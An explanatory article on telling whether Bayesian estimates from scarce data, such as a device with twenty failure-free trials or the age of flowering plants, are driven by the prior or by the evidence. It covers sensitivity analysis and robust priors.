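# Estimating quantities with almost no data: how to tell whether a result comes from the prior or from the evidence

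## What the prior does when there are few observations

Bayesian inference estimates an unknown quantity by combining data with an assumption made before seeing them. The assumption, called the prior, is a probability distribution over the quantity's possible values. The result is a second distribution, called the posterior. People who start from different priors usually reach nearly the same posterior when they have plenty of data, but they may not when they have very little. The estimate can then depend almost entirely on the prior, even though it has the same form as any other estimate, a number with an interval around it.

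Such cases are common when the event of interest is rare. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, mention a surgeon with a perfect record so far, a vaccine trial with no major side effects and an airline that has never had a fatality. In each case the count of events is zero, but few people would accept zero as the estimate of the risk, so the estimate has to come from something other than the count.

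### Twenty trials without a failure

Suppose engineers test a new device 20 times and it works every time. They want to estimate its failure rate $p$, the probability that it fails on any one use. If the trials are independent and $p$ is constant, the probability of 20 successes in a row is $(1-p)^{20}$. This expression, treated as a function of $p$ with the data held fixed, is the likelihood. It equals 0.12 for a failure rate of one in ten, 0.82 for one in a hundred and 0.98 for one in a thousand. The test is therefore strong evidence against high failure rates but barely distinguishes between low ones. A device that fails once in a thousand uses would very probably pass, and so would one that fails once in a million.

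Bayes' rule multiplies the prior density $\pi(p)$ by the likelihood and rescales the product so that the total probability is 1:

$$\pi(p \mid \text{data}) = \frac{(1-p)^{20}\,\pi(p)}{\int_0^1 (1-q)^{20}\,\pi(q)\,dq}$$

*The Bayesian Way* (2025) points out that the data enter this formula only through the likelihood. Two analysts who agree on the likelihood $(1-p)^{20}$ can reach different posteriors only if their priors differ. Leonard Savage, a founder of modern Bayesian statistics, said in a lecture printed in Savage, Bartlett and colleagues' *The Foundations of Statistical Inference* (1962) that data "tell us only how to modify our opinions".

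Three common priors give different posteriors for the device's failure rate. The uniform prior spreads probability evenly over all rates from 0 to 1. The Jeffreys prior puts more weight near 0 and 1. The log-uniform prior used here gives the same probability to each of the six orders of magnitude between one in a million and 1. The estimate in the table is the posterior mean, which is also the probability that the twenty-first trial fails.

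| Prior | Estimated failure rate | Probability that the rate is below 1% | Probability that the rate is below 14% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 4.5% | 19% | 96% |
| Jeffreys | 2.4% | 48% | 99% |
| Log-uniform, one in a million to 1 | 0.5% | 88% | 99.9% |

The arithmetic shows where the estimates come from. The uniform and Jeffreys priors both belong to the beta family, whose densities are proportional to $p^{a-1}(1-p)^{b-1}$. After $r$ failures in $n$ trials, a Beta$(a,b)$ prior gives a posterior mean of

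$$\frac{a+r}{a+b+n}$$

Winkler and colleagues read such a prior as equivalent to having already seen $a$ events in $a+b$ trials. The uniform prior has $a=b=1$, so it acts like one earlier failure in two earlier trials, and the estimate is 1/22. The Jeffreys prior has $a=b=\tfrac12$ and gives 0.5/21. Since the engineers saw no failures, $r$ is zero and the whole numerator is $a$: an imaginary failure in one case, half of one in the other. The log-uniform density is proportional to $1/p$, and its posterior mean works out as

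$$\frac{1/21}{\ln 10^6-\left(1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1{20}\right)}\approx\frac{0.0476}{10.2}$$

or just under 0.5%.

We can also ask, without using a prior, which failure rates would make 20 trials without a failure surprising. Setting $(1-p)^{20}=0.05$ gives $p\approx 13.9\%$, the 95% upper confidence bound. A device with that failure rate would pass all 20 trials 5% of the time, and one with a higher rate would pass them less often. Because $\ln 0.05\approx -3$, the bound for $n$ trials without a failure is approximately $3/n$, which gives 15% here. This approximation is called the "rule of three". Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, trace the rule to this exact one-sided limit and report that none of the other popular frequentist methods lead to it.

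A confidence bound describes how often such a record would occur, and converting it into a probability about this device requires a prior. The last column of the table shows that all three priors put more than 95% of the posterior probability below 14%, so the 20 trials are enough to conclude with reasonable confidence that the rate is below that level, whichever of the three is used. But the posterior probability that the rate is below 1% ranges from 19% to 88%, depending on the prior.

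For this reason, the term *prior-driven* is useful for describing individual conclusions, not a whole dataset or analysis. A conclusion is prior-driven if another defensible prior would change it with the same data. "The device probably fails less than once in a hundred uses" is prior-driven, while "The device probably fails less than 14% of the time" is not, at least among these priors. Someone with good reason to expect one failure in four, such as a long record with a nearly identical model, could still reject the 14% conclusion. The disagreement would then be about whether that record applies.

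The exact value of the 95% posterior upper bound depends on the prior. It is 13.3% under the uniform prior, 9.0% under the Jeffreys prior and 2.6% under the log-uniform prior. All three results support the looser claim that the rate is under 14%.

Even that claim depends on an assumption, because the likelihood is also a model. If the engineers ran all 20 trials on one unusually good specimen, or in mild weather, then $(1-p)^{20}$ is the wrong expression for the device customers will use. In *Stable Decision Problems*, Kadane and Chuang (1976) see no reason to be more certain of the likelihood function than of the prior.

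### Why no prior is neutral

A uniform prior seems to contain no information, so it looks like a natural way to keep the prior from influencing the result. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace used it extensively, reasoning that without a reason to favour one value over another, all should count equally.

A quantity can be written on more than one scale, and a uniform prior means something different on each. According to *Three Lectures on Probability and Statistics* (2016), someone with only vague knowledge of a parameter has equally vague knowledge of its reciprocal and its logarithm, so a uniform prior could just as well be used for either of those. The three choices contradict each other. For the device, the reciprocal $1/p$ is the average number of uses up to and including the first failure. A uniform prior on $p$ puts half its probability on an average of fewer than two uses, and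 99% on fewer than a hundred. Hardly any engineer would believe that about a product that has reached testing. The same objection came up in the debate over how readily life begins, where a uniform prior on the rate favours high rates before any evidence is considered.

A log-uniform prior avoids favouring high failure rates, but it needs bounds, and the bounds are assumptions too. After 20 trials without a failure, the estimate is 1.4% with a lower bound of one in a thousand, 0.5% with one in a million, and 0.3% with one in a billion. It approaches zero as the lower bound does. The trials cannot help in choosing between these bounds, because 20 successes are almost certain at any failure rate near them.

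In 1946 the statistician Harold Jeffreys proposed a rule that removes the dependence on scale. It makes the prior proportional to the square root of the Fisher information, which measures how much the data can be expected to reveal about the parameter near each of its values. For a fixed number of trials $n$, the Fisher information is $n/[p(1-p)]$, so the prior is proportional to $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is the Beta$(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ distribution. Applying the rule to $p$, $\log p$ or $1/p$ gives priors that agree once converted to the same scale.

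But the rule also makes the prior depend on the plan of the experiment. In Lancaster University's *Bayesian statistics* notes, the rule gives a different prior when the plan is to continue until the event first happens: Beta$(0,\tfrac12)$, whose density near zero behaves like $1/p$. The shape of the likelihood does not depend on the plan. In Savage's example of 6 red-eyed flies in a sample of 100, it is the same whether the experimenter meant to examine 100 flies or to stop at the sixth red-eyed one. So two engineers with the same 20 successes and the same likelihood could both follow Jeffreys' rule and start from different priors because they had different plans for when to stop.

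The Haldane prior, named after the biologist J. B. S. Haldane, comes closer to representing no information. It is the limiting case Beta$(0,0)$, with density proportional to $1/[p(1-p)]$, and in the beta formula it corresponds to zero earlier failures in zero earlier trials. The total area under its density is infinite, so it is not a true probability distribution, and statisticians call such priors improper. This is often harmless, because after at least one failure and one success the posterior is an ordinary distribution whose mean is exactly the observed frequency $r/n$.

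With no failures in 20 trials, the method gives no valid posterior. The posterior would have to be proportional to $(1-p)^{19}/p$, which still has infinite area near zero and so can't be rescaled to total 1. Starting from a Beta$(a,a)$ prior and letting $a$ shrink toward zero doesn't solve the problem. The estimate, $a/(2a+20)$, goes to zero, and Winkler and colleagues show that the 95% posterior bound does too. An analyst who took this limit would conclude from 20 trials that the device never fails.

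Statisticians still disagree about which default prior to use for zero counts. Tuyl and colleagues support the uniform prior, showing that among the common non-informative choices only it and one proposed by the econometrician Arnold Zellner agree with the rule of three. That is a fair argument for using the uniform prior to set an upper bound, but a weaker one for using it to produce an estimate, since the rule of three gives no estimate for the prior to match. Semkow (2023), in *Zero-Class Poisson for Rare-Event Studies*, found no acceptable classical solution for detectors that register no counts, and compared several uniform and reference priors. Winkler and colleagues reject the search for a default non-informative prior in this setting, arguing that if the usual non-informative priors give different answers, they are not really non-informative.

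Jeffreys came to hold a modest view of his rules for choosing priors. In the 1930s he held that a body of evidence justifies exactly one probability, but in the 1950s he suggested that scientists might settle on priors by international agreement, as they had with units of measurement (Kass and Wasserman, 1996, *The Selection of Prior Distributions by Formal Rules*). Such a convention makes results comparable but does not make them right, and Kass and Wasserman warn that trusting any default prior is dangerous when the sample is small relative to the number of parameters.

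A flat prior can also produce too much confidence. In *The general problem I have with noninformatively-derived Bayesian probabilities* (2015), the statistician Andrew Gelman gives the example of a weak result, with a two-sided p-value of 0.2. Combining it with a flat prior gives a 90% posterior probability that the effect is positive. Gelman does not believe the 90% and would rather use real prior information to bound the probability.

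### When the prior stops mattering

The exact choice of prior has little effect on most measurements, and Savage used the example of weighing a potato to explain why. Someone holding the potato has only a vague idea of its weight, but would probably accept that 146 grams and 147 grams are about equally likely. Suppose their prior density varies by no more than a few per cent across any 10-gram stretch between 100 and 300 grams, and is not enormously higher anywhere outside that range. They then weigh the potato on a balance whose errors have a standard deviation of 1 gram, and it reads 174.3 grams. The likelihood is close to zero more than 5 grams from the reading, and the prior is nearly flat within those 5 grams. The posterior is therefore very nearly a normal distribution centred on 174.3 grams with a standard deviation of 1 gram, whatever the exact prior was.

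Ward Edwards, Harold Lindman and Savage developed this argument in 1963 under the name of stable estimation. It needs three things:

- The likelihood is concentrated in a narrow region.
- The prior density is almost constant inside that region.
- The prior density is not vastly greater anywhere outside it.

*Exchangeability, the 'Histogram Theorem', and population inference* (2015) shows how close to flat the prior has to be in a simple case where it varies by at most a factor of $1+\beta$ over all the possible values. Each posterior probability is then within the same factor of the one that a flat prior would give. For example, if the prior varies by at most 5% and a flat prior would give a probability of 10%, the posterior probability is between about 9.5% and 10.5%.

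The device fails the first two conditions. The likelihood of the potato's weight falls away on both sides of the reading, but the likelihood of the failure rate falls away only on the high side, so every rate from zero to about 14% remains compatible with the data. Between one in a million and 14%, the Jeffreys density varies by a factor of about 350 and the log-uniform density by a factor of 140,000. The uniform prior is constant, but that does not justify using it, because the condition concerns what the engineers actually believe. Anyone who finds a rate between 0.1% and 1% about as plausible as one between 1% and 10% does not have a flat density over $p$. The third condition causes less trouble in this example, although it would fail for the person who expects one failure in four.

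Savage described inferring an upper bound on a danger from a perfect safety record as a less satisfactory situation, but one that can still lead to useful inequalities. The 14% bound is one such inequality.

More trials without a failure lower the upper bound on the failure rate, but the estimate still depends on the prior. After $n$ trials with no failures, the uniform prior gives $1/(n+2)$ and the Jeffreys prior gives $0.5/(n+1)$. Both shrink as $n$ grows, but the first stays about twice the second. Whether that matters depends on how the estimate is used. Winkler and colleagues became interested in the problem when Casey, the newborn daughter of his colleague Smith, tested positive in an experimental screening programme for metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives and no false positives. The chance that she had the disorder depended on the test's false-positive rate, and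 even after 13,000 observations, different ways of estimating that rate gave answers that differed by more than a factor of two. They took the disorder to affect one newborn in 250,000 and the test to catch 99.9% of cases. Using the rule of three for the false-positive rate gives a 1.8% chance that Casey was ill, and using the observed rate of zero makes it certain. A prior based on knowledge of the test and consultation with medical experts gave 5.3%. The Jeffreys prior would have given about 9.4%.

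The 1.8% also shows how assuming a high false-positive rate, which seems cautious, can mislead by making a positive result easier to dismiss.

Observing the event brings the estimates from different priors closer together. After 5 failures in 100 trials, the uniform, Jeffreys and log-uniform priors give 5.9%, 5.4% and 5.0%. So for a rate, whether data are scarce depends more on the number of events than on the number of trials. More generally, it depends on the size of what someone is trying to detect. *The Prior Can Generally Only Be Understood in the Context of the Likelihood* (Gelman, Simpson and Betancourt, 2017) discusses a survey of 3,000 people that researchers used to compare the sex ratios of children born to different groups of parents. True differences in these ratios are certainly below one percentage point, and the survey was far too imprecise to detect them. A uniform prior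 amounted to a strong claim that the difference could be large, which made the result worse. The same survey and prior would have worked well for differences of five points or more.

D'Agostini's *Overcoming Priors Anxiety* (1999) offers a quick test for routine work. The analyst computes the answer with a uniform prior, then checks whether the value is disturbing or its standard deviation is about as wide as their prior uncertainty. If either is true, the prior needs proper thought. For the device, the uniform prior gives a failure probability of 4.5% with a standard deviation of 4.3%. An engineer who had expected about one failure in a thousand should think about the prior before accepting that result.

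### A prior-driven result can still be right

A prior-driven conclusion can still be sound, because the prior may hold better knowledge than the data. Winkler and colleagues describe a new contrast agent, a substance that radiologists give patients before a scan. The old agent caused a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. None of the 167 patients given the new one has had such a reaction. The rule of three puts the upper limit on the new agent's risk at 1.8%, twelve times the known risk of the old agent, and a hospital that relied on that figure alone might avoid the new agent for no good reason. Long experience with the old agent is surely relevant and should be included in the prior.

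In one example, an analyst sets the prior mean at 0.15%, the old agent's risk, and gives a 95% chance that the new agent's risk is below 0.75%. A beta distribution fitted to both judgements carries only as much weight as data from 28 patients. After adding the 167 new patients, the estimated risk is 0.022% and the 95% upper bound is 0.11%.

The bound is more reliable than the estimate. When Winkler and colleagues kept the prior mean at 0.15% and varied the weight of the prior from 1 patient to 5,000, the bound moved a good deal but never rose above 0.4%. Over the same range, the beta formula gives estimates from about 0.001% to about 0.15%. Experience with the old agent supports the claim that the new one is unlikely to be much worse, but it gives much weaker support to the claim that the new one is seven times safer, which comes largely from the shape of the fitted curve near zero. The old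 agent would have caused an average of 0.25 reactions in 167 patients, so seeing none with the new agent is weak evidence of an improvement.

Knowledge of this kind can also come from people, who can test it before any data arrive. *The Prior*, a post on a statistics blog, describes a children's aid society that wanted to predict whether a judge would find that a child had been neglected. Social workers, lawyers and judges spent two days building a scoring rule. The organisers made up cases overnight, the experts judged each one, and the group revised the rule wherever its prediction differed from their judgement. The final rule predicted a finding of neglect if a child scored worst on any one of five dimensions, such as food or shelter, or second worst on at least three. The author estimates that such a process costs 20,000 dollars or more, and does not know what became of the rule. The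 exercise showed that the rule matched what the experts expected judges to do, but only real court decisions could have shown whether the experts were right.

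## Comparing the posterior with the prior

A posterior on its own does not show how much of it was there before the data. The direct way to find out is to run the whole model again with the data removed and put the two results side by side. The analyst sets the likelihood to 1 for every parameter value and leaves the rest of the model alone. Bayes' rule then returns the prior, and the software reports it for every quantity the model calculates, including the one in the conclusion. (Power-scaling, a gentler relative of this check, weakens the likelihood slightly instead of removing it.)

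The run is useful even though the analyst chose the priors. Those priors are for the model's inputs, and together they can imply a prior for the output that nobody would have chosen.

### The prior a model actually uses

Biologists who date evolutionary splits often run into this problem, because an ancestor has to be older than its descendants. Suppose a biologist gives each of two nested splits a uniform prior between 0 and 100 million years ago. The model discards every combination in which the later split is older than the earlier one. The earlier split's age is then the larger of two random draws from that range, so its prior mean rises from 50 to 67 million years.

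Longer chains make the effect stronger. Álvarez-Carretero, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *On the origin of animals and placental mammals*, count 11 ages on the line from the human–chimpanzee ancestor back to the common ancestor of placental mammals. If all 11 had that same uniform prior, the oldest would have a mean of 92 million years and a 1 in 2,048 probability of being under 50 million, where the biologist intended 1 in 2.

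Biologists call the prior that emerges from these interactions the effective prior. In *Constraining uncertainty in the timescale of angiosperm evolution*, Barba‐Montoya, dos Reis and colleagues (2018) tried uniform priors on all 52 of their fossil-dated splits, to avoid favouring any age within a split's range. Truncation moved most of the prior probability for the ages of major plant groups close to the oldest age allowed. In *Total-Evidence Dating under the Fossilized Birth–Death Process*, Zhang, Stadler and colleagues (2016) set a prior with a mean of 396 million years for the root of a tree of wasps, bees and ants, but when they ran one version of the model without data, the mean was 487 million years. *Comparison of different strategies for using fossil calibrations* found large differences between specified and effective priors in seed plants, with old splits pushed towards their maximum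 ages and young ones towards their minimum.

In such a case, an analyst who compared the posterior with the specified prior would wrongly attribute the shift to the data, when the model's constraints had caused it.

### Contraction, overlap and information gained

Plotting the two curves is often enough. For a number, the simplest measure is contraction, the share of the prior variance that the data removed. Take a quantity with a normal prior, mean 50 and standard deviation 10, and a measurement with a standard error of 5. Precisions add, so the posterior precision is $1/100+1/25=1/20$, the posterior variance is 20 and the standard deviation is 4.5. Then

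$$\text{contraction}=1-\frac{\text{posterior variance}}{\text{prior variance}}=1-\frac{20}{100}=0.80$$

The posterior mean is 0.2 times the prior mean plus 0.8 times the measurement. In this model, the weight on the measurement equals the contraction. Both are $\tau^2/(\tau^2+s^2)$, where $\tau$ is the prior standard deviation and $s$ is the standard error.

Widening the prior's standard deviation to 100 while keeping the same measurement raises the contraction to 10,000/10,025, or 0.998. The posterior standard deviation also rises, from 4.5 to 5.0, so the analyst is slightly less certain than before despite the higher contraction.

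Overlap compares whole curves. It is the area that lies under both densities, which runs from 0 when they share no values to 100% when they coincide:

$$\text{overlap}=\int \min\{\pi(\theta),\,\pi(\theta\mid\text{data})\}\,d\theta$$

Comparing the posterior with the prior works well for finding out which data matter. *Fitting stochastic predator-prey models using both population density and kill rate data* (2019) fitted a model to data from a simulated population, with and without records of how many prey the predators killed. In one setting, the prior and posterior for the two parameters describing predation were almost the same without the kill records, but barely overlapped when the records were included.

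Many ecologists treat an overlap above 35% between prior and posterior as a warning. The threshold comes from the biostatisticians Garrett and Zeger, who in 2000 described a parameter as weakly identified when the data provide so little information about it that its prior and posterior are similar. A contributor to *discussion on identifiability and bayesian inference* (2022), an exchange on Andrew Gelman's statistics blog, notes that applications had used the threshold only with uniform priors. *Using theory-driven Integrated Population Models to evaluate competitive outcomes in stage-structured systems* (2025) later applied it to log-normal priors on how strongly competitors reduce each other's fecundity. These parameters looked identifiable under two sets of priors and weakly identifiable under a third, very narrow set.

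The 35% threshold is also strict for normal distributions. When a normal prior and posterior have the same mean, their overlap falls below 35% only once the posterior standard deviation is about a fifth of the prior's, which is a contraction of about 0.96. The measurement above, with 80% of the weight on the data, gives an overlap of 63% if it lands on the prior mean, even though nobody would ordinarily call that quantity weakly identified.

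The third measure is the information gained, or Kullback–Leibler divergence from prior to posterior:

$$\int \pi(\theta\mid\text{data})\,\log_2\frac{\pi(\theta\mid\text{data})}{\pi(\theta)}\,d\theta$$

Information gain is measured in bits. Ruling out half of a uniform prior's range and learning nothing about the other half gains one bit. Unlike contraction, information gain also depends on how far the centre moves. In the normal example, contraction is 0.80 whether the measurement is 50 or 70, but a measurement of 50 gains 0.6 bits and a measurement of 70, which moves the mean to 66, gains 2.4.

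The device that passed 20 trials shows how far the measures can disagree:

| Measure | Uniform prior | Jeffreys prior | Log-uniform prior, one in a million to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contraction of the failure rate | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Contraction of its logarithm | −0.60 | −0.49 | 0.41 |
| Overlap | 18% | 24% | 78% |
| Information gained | 3.0 bits | 2.3 bits | 0.3 bits |

Contraction of the failure rate is close to 1 under every prior, even though the conclusion that the rate is below 1% comes from the prior. This is because the trials ruled out high rates, which supplied nearly all the prior variance. On a logarithmic scale, contraction is negative for two of the priors. These priors put most of their probability in the top one or two orders of magnitude. The data excluded much of that region, so the remaining probability was spread over a wider range of orders of magnitude.

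Overlap and information gained do not depend on the scale, so they are safer for a rate or any other quantity that could span several orders of magnitude. They still depend on the prior. With the same 20 trials, the failure rate is weakly identified by the 35% guideline under the log-uniform prior but not under the other two. Contraction suits quantities with a natural scale and a roughly symmetric posterior, where it is a weight that people can interpret.

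### The prior as a number of observations

Another approach is to calculate the prior's effective sample size, the number of observations it is worth. In the simplest version, Winkler and colleagues treat a Beta$(a,b)$ prior as $a+b$ earlier trials. *Bayesian Power‐Based Sample Size Determination for Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* uses this rule to set up three priors with means of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, each worth two observations. For a normal prior, the effective sample size is the variance of one observation divided by the prior variance. If the measurement with standard error 5 was an average of 25 observations, each with a standard deviation of 25, the prior is worth $(25/10)^2=6.25$ observations. The data's share of the total is again $25/31.25=0.80$.

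Morita, Thall and Müller extended the idea in 2008 to priors without such a formula. According to *Bayesian methods for the design and interpretation of clinical trials*, the analyst widens the prior until its variance is very large, adds $n$ hypothetical observations, and looks for the $n$ at which the result carries as much information as the original prior. Other versions match different features, and *Enhancing interpretability for Bayesian basket trial designs by effective sample size* lists Kullback–Leibler divergence, variance and the curvature of the log density among the options.

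Researchers can calculate how many observations a prior is equivalent to without any real data, so they can do it while planning a study. They must assume how noisy the data will be, though. *Bayesian prior elicitation on the efficacy of medical therapies* turned expert opinion about a drug for Crohn's disease into a normal prior with a standard deviation of 1.70. By the paper's formula, that prior carries as much information as data from about 4 patients if the standard deviation of the data is 3.5, and 22 patients if it is 8.

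A prior's size computed in advance cannot show whether the prior and the data conflict, so Reimherr, Meng and Nicolae (2014), in *Being an informed Bayesian*, compute it from the actual observations. They take subsets of $k$ observations and calculate the average posterior uncertainty under the analyst's prior. Then they find how many observations someone with a default "baseline" prior would need to reach the same uncertainty. The prior's size, $M(k)$, is that number minus $k$. It stays roughly constant as $k$ grows if the prior and the data agree. If they conflict, it tends to fall and can become negative. A value of −30 at 100 observations means the analyst is about as uncertain as someone with the baseline prior and 70 observations.

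For the device, this method uses the uniform prior as the baseline and variance as the measure of uncertainty. After 20 successes, the log-uniform prior leaves the same variance as the uniform prior does after about 70. The log-uniform prior is therefore equivalent to about 50 additional trials, more than twice the 20 the engineers ran. After 10 successes the figure would be about 27, so this prior has no single equivalent sample size.

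A prior with a small effective sample size can still distort an estimate. The uniform prior is equivalent to only 2 trials, but the 4.5% estimate comes from the imaginary failure that the prior added.

### The age of flowering plants

In evolutionary biology, running an analysis without the data changed how researchers read a set of published results. The DNA of two species differs more the longer ago they split, but the difference reflects the rate of change multiplied by time, so rapid change over a short period produces the same difference as slow change over a long one. To separate rate from time, biologists use fossils to set priors, called calibrations, on the ages of certain splits.

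Researchers disagree about the age of the most recent common ancestor of all living flowering plants. The oldest undisputed fossils come from the Early Cretaceous, which began about 145 million years ago. Molecular studies have typically put the ancestor tens of millions of years earlier, in the Triassic or Jurassic.

Brown and Smith (2017), in *The Past Sure is Tense*, reran two earlier studies with and without the DNA sequences. Without the sequences, the model gave an Early Cretaceous origin a probability of essentially zero. Nobody had specified that probability; it came from combining the fossil calibrations with the prior on how lineages branch. Under the usual log-normal calibrations, almost all of the 24 fossil-calibrated splits had posteriors that were indistinguishable from their priors.

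For the flowering-plant ancestor itself, adding the sequences did make the estimated age much younger, though still Early Jurassic or older, as Sauquet, Ramírez-Barahona and Magallón point out in *The age of flowering plants is unknown*. The data moved the estimate towards the fossil ages but could not overcome the prior. The paper also gives evidence that more sequence data would not help. One group obtained 175–238 million years from 3 genes and 192–253 million from 76. Another used the same sequences twice and obtained 139.0–139.5 million years with a strict maximum age and 160–256 million without it. Sauquet and colleagues conclude that the age is best described as unknown, somewhere between about 140 and 270 million years.

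Clark and Donoghue (2025), in *Uncertainty in the timing of diversification of flowering plants*, disputed the idea that the method itself is biased against a Cretaceous origin. They analysed one dataset with five maximum ages, each reflecting a different view of which fossils count as flowering plants, and reported the effective prior each time. The maxima were soft, with a 2.5% tail for older ages. Three of the five runs gave these ranges, in millions of years:

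| Maximum age | Effective prior | Posterior |
|---|---|---|
| 128.6 | 126.3–130.0 | 129.4–130.5 |
| 142.8 | 133.9–148.7 | 145.0–155.3 |
| 247.3 | 175.8–251.2 | 201.9–250.6 |

The first row counters Sauquet and colleagues' suggestion that current methods could not produce a Cretaceous age without a hard limit. But the table as a whole supports the broader complaint, because the estimated age changes with the maximum age. Clark and Donoghue accept this and say the dispute is over a few ambiguous fossils. They prefer the middle row because they consider the older candidates too doubtful to use.

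The check is still needed when the fossil evidence is better. Wu, Álvarez-Carretero and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated analysis of fossils and molecular divergence time*, derived calibrations from a statistical model of more than 25,000 fossil finds and entered them in three ways. Curves that closely followed the fossil model's output gave an origin 212–261 million years ago. Uniform priors over the same ranges gave 158–173 million years with soft limits and 151–153 million with hard ones. Wu and colleagues had to run the model without sequences to see that the curves, which looked most faithful to the fossil model, had produced the effective priors furthest from the fossil estimates. They therefore chose the hard limits.

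Even when a posterior follows its prior, the data may be informative. Budd and Mann showed in 2024 that lowering the maximum age allowed for animals changed the estimated age, and concluded that molecular clocks are uninformative about it. Álvarez-Carretero and colleagues repeated the comparison and obtained an estimate of 658–745 million years with a maximum of 833 million, and 578–580 million with a maximum of 580 million. They then calculated the probability of the sequences under each version of the model, and it was more than $10^{19}$ times higher with the 833-million-year maximum. The data were therefore informative, but the lower maximum kept the estimate away from the ages they supported. This result depends on the assumed model of how evolutionary rates vary, and the test covered animals and placental mammals, so it does not settle the case of flowering plants.

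Their other point applies directly to Brown and Smith's 24 splits. Sequences can show that one split is twice as old as another but provide little information about either age. The distribution of each age, plotted separately, would then look unchanged by the data, even though the joint distribution had changed a great deal.

### How the comparison can mislead

As the normal example shows, the easiest way to get a misleading contraction score close to 1 is to start with an unreasonably wide prior, since almost any data will look informative against it. A high score is meaningful only if the prior reasonably described what people believed. It helps to report the posterior's standard deviation next to the score, in the units of the decision. Readers can then judge whether a standard deviation of 5, for example, is small enough for the decision, and widening the prior does not reduce it.

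Comparing only the centres can make informative data look uninformative. If the prior mean is 50 and the measurement is also 50, the posterior mean stays at 50, but the standard deviation falls from 10 to 4.5, just as it would after a measurement of 70. How far the centre moves depends both on how informative the data are and on how much they disagree with the prior. *Deep history of an ancient subterranean crustacean* compares shapes and widths for this reason. Of its four fossil-dated splits, one had a posterior curve nearly the same as its prior, which suggests that the fossil determined its age. Another stayed within its prior range but became more sharply peaked, and a third became broader.

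A posterior can move far from the prior for a parameter that the data can never determine, because they constrain only its combination with another unknown. Suppose two unknowns have normal priors with mean 0 and standard deviations of 10 and 5, and the data show that their sum is exactly 20. The first unknown's mean moves from 0 to 16, with a contraction of 0.80. A direct measurement of that unknown with standard error 5 would give the same contraction. A hundred such measurements would raise the contraction to 0.998, but a hundred more readings of the sum would leave it at 0.80.

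## Changing the prior to see whether the conclusion changes

Comparing a posterior with its prior shows how far the data shifted that one prior, but a different prior might have led to a different answer. To check, the analyst changes the prior, keeps the data and likelihood the same, and recalculates the result. Statisticians call this prior sensitivity analysis, and it directly tests whether a conclusion is prior-driven.

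### The procedure

1. State the conclusion that matters, in the form in which someone will use it: "the failure rate is below 1%", or "replace these pipes first".
2. List priors that informed people could hold, with a reason for each.
3. Recompute the conclusion under every prior on the list.
4. Report the whole range, and say which priors produced its two ends.

It is best to finish the list of priors before computing anything, because an analyst who already knows which ones give awkward answers will easily think of objections to them.

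In *Bayesian Robustness*, Ruggeri describes a gas company that had to decide which of its cast-iron pipes to replace first. The network had 150 failures in six years on 312 km of pipe, and the analysts divided it into eight classes by location, diameter and depth. Company experts could not say how many failures to expect per kilometre, but they could compare the classes in pairs, and the analysts turned those comparisons into priors. For each class, the analysts took the quartiles of the experts' answers and considered every prior that puts a quarter of its probability in each of the four intervals.

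Under these priors, the estimate for narrow, shallow pipes under the street ran from 0.147 to 0.305 failures per kilometre per year, and the estimate for wide, shallow pipes under the street ran from 0.116 to 0.167. The ranges overlap, so the analysts could not yet say which class was worse. They then divided the experts' answers into eight intervals instead of four, and the ranges shrank to 0.187–0.249 and 0.127–0.147. The narrow, shallow pipes under the street now had the highest estimated failure rate of all eight classes under every prior in the set. The analysts got this result by describing the experts' beliefs in more detail, without any new failure data, although eight intervals is a fine division for the opinions of 14 people.

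The company also had to decide whether to replace any pipes. Suppose it replaces a class of pipe if there is more than a 20% probability that its failure rate exceeds some critical level. For the narrow pipes, every prior leads to replacement if the critical level is below 0.21, and none does if it is above 0.32. Between those values the decision depends on the prior, and Ruggeri recommends further investigation.

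### Choosing alternatives that differ

A list of priors is only useful if they differ in ways that could matter. The main ones are centre, width, tails and bounds.

In the normal model, it is easy to predict what happens when the prior's centre moves. In the previous section's example, where the measurement gets 80% of the weight, moving the prior mean by 10 moves the posterior mean by 2. How much the prior's width matters depends on the data. If the prior mean is 50 and the measurement is 70, doubling the prior's standard deviation moves the posterior mean from 66 to 68.8. If the measurement is also 50, the same change leaves the posterior mean at 50.

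Tails are easier to overlook, because two priors can both match everything an expert has said and differ only far from the centre. Ruggeri repeats an example from the statistician James Berger, in which an expert gives a median of 0 and quartiles of −1 and 1 for an unknown quantity. A normal distribution with variance 2.19 fits this description, and so does a Cauchy distribution, which has much heavier tails. The table gives the posterior mean after one measurement with a standard error of 1.

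| Measurement | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4.5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal prior | 0 | 0.69 | 1.37 | 3.09 | 6.87 |
| Cauchy prior | 0 | 0.52 | 1.27 | 4.09 | 9.80 |

The normal prior always pulls the estimate about 31% of the way back to zero. The Cauchy prior gives more probability to distant values, so it pulls the estimate back less when the measurement is far from zero. For measurements up to 2, the choice of prior hardly matters, but at 10 the two estimates are almost three standard errors apart. Asking the expert for quartiles again would not show which prior to use, but asking what they would conclude from a measurement of 10 could help.

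A prior's bounds matter most when the likelihood is flat near them, as it is near the log-uniform prior's lower bound in the 20-trial example. A hard bound also gives every value outside it zero probability, which no amount of data can change.

### Bounds over a whole set of priors

A short list of priors can always miss one that would have changed the answer. Berger's *An Overview of Robust Bayesian Analysis* surveys a more systematic approach, in which the analyst defines a set of priors and finds the smallest and largest answers they give. This is called "global" analysis, whereas "local" analysis measures how much a very small change to one prior affects the answer.

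One widely studied set starts from a base prior $\pi_0$ and allows for the possibility that part of it is wrong. Berger and Berliner (1986), in *Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors*, consider all priors of the form

$$\pi=(1-\varepsilon)\,\pi_0+\varepsilon\,q$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the share of the prior in doubt and $q$, the "contamination", is any distribution from an agreed class.

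Suppose researchers expect an event to occur about once in a thousand trials and use a Beta(1, 999) prior, which has that mean. They then run 100 trials without seeing the event. The posterior is Beta(1, 1099), with a mean of 0.091%, and gives a rate of 1% or more a probability of about 1 in 63,000. Now let 10% of the prior be anything at all. To make a rate of 1% or more as probable as possible, the contamination has to sit at exactly 1%, the value in that region that fits the data best. The base prior gives the data a probability of 999/1099, so the posterior probability rises to

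$$\frac{0.1\times 0.99^{100}}{0.9\times\frac{999}{1099}+0.1\times 0.99^{100}}\approx\frac{0.037}{0.855}\approx 4.3\%$$

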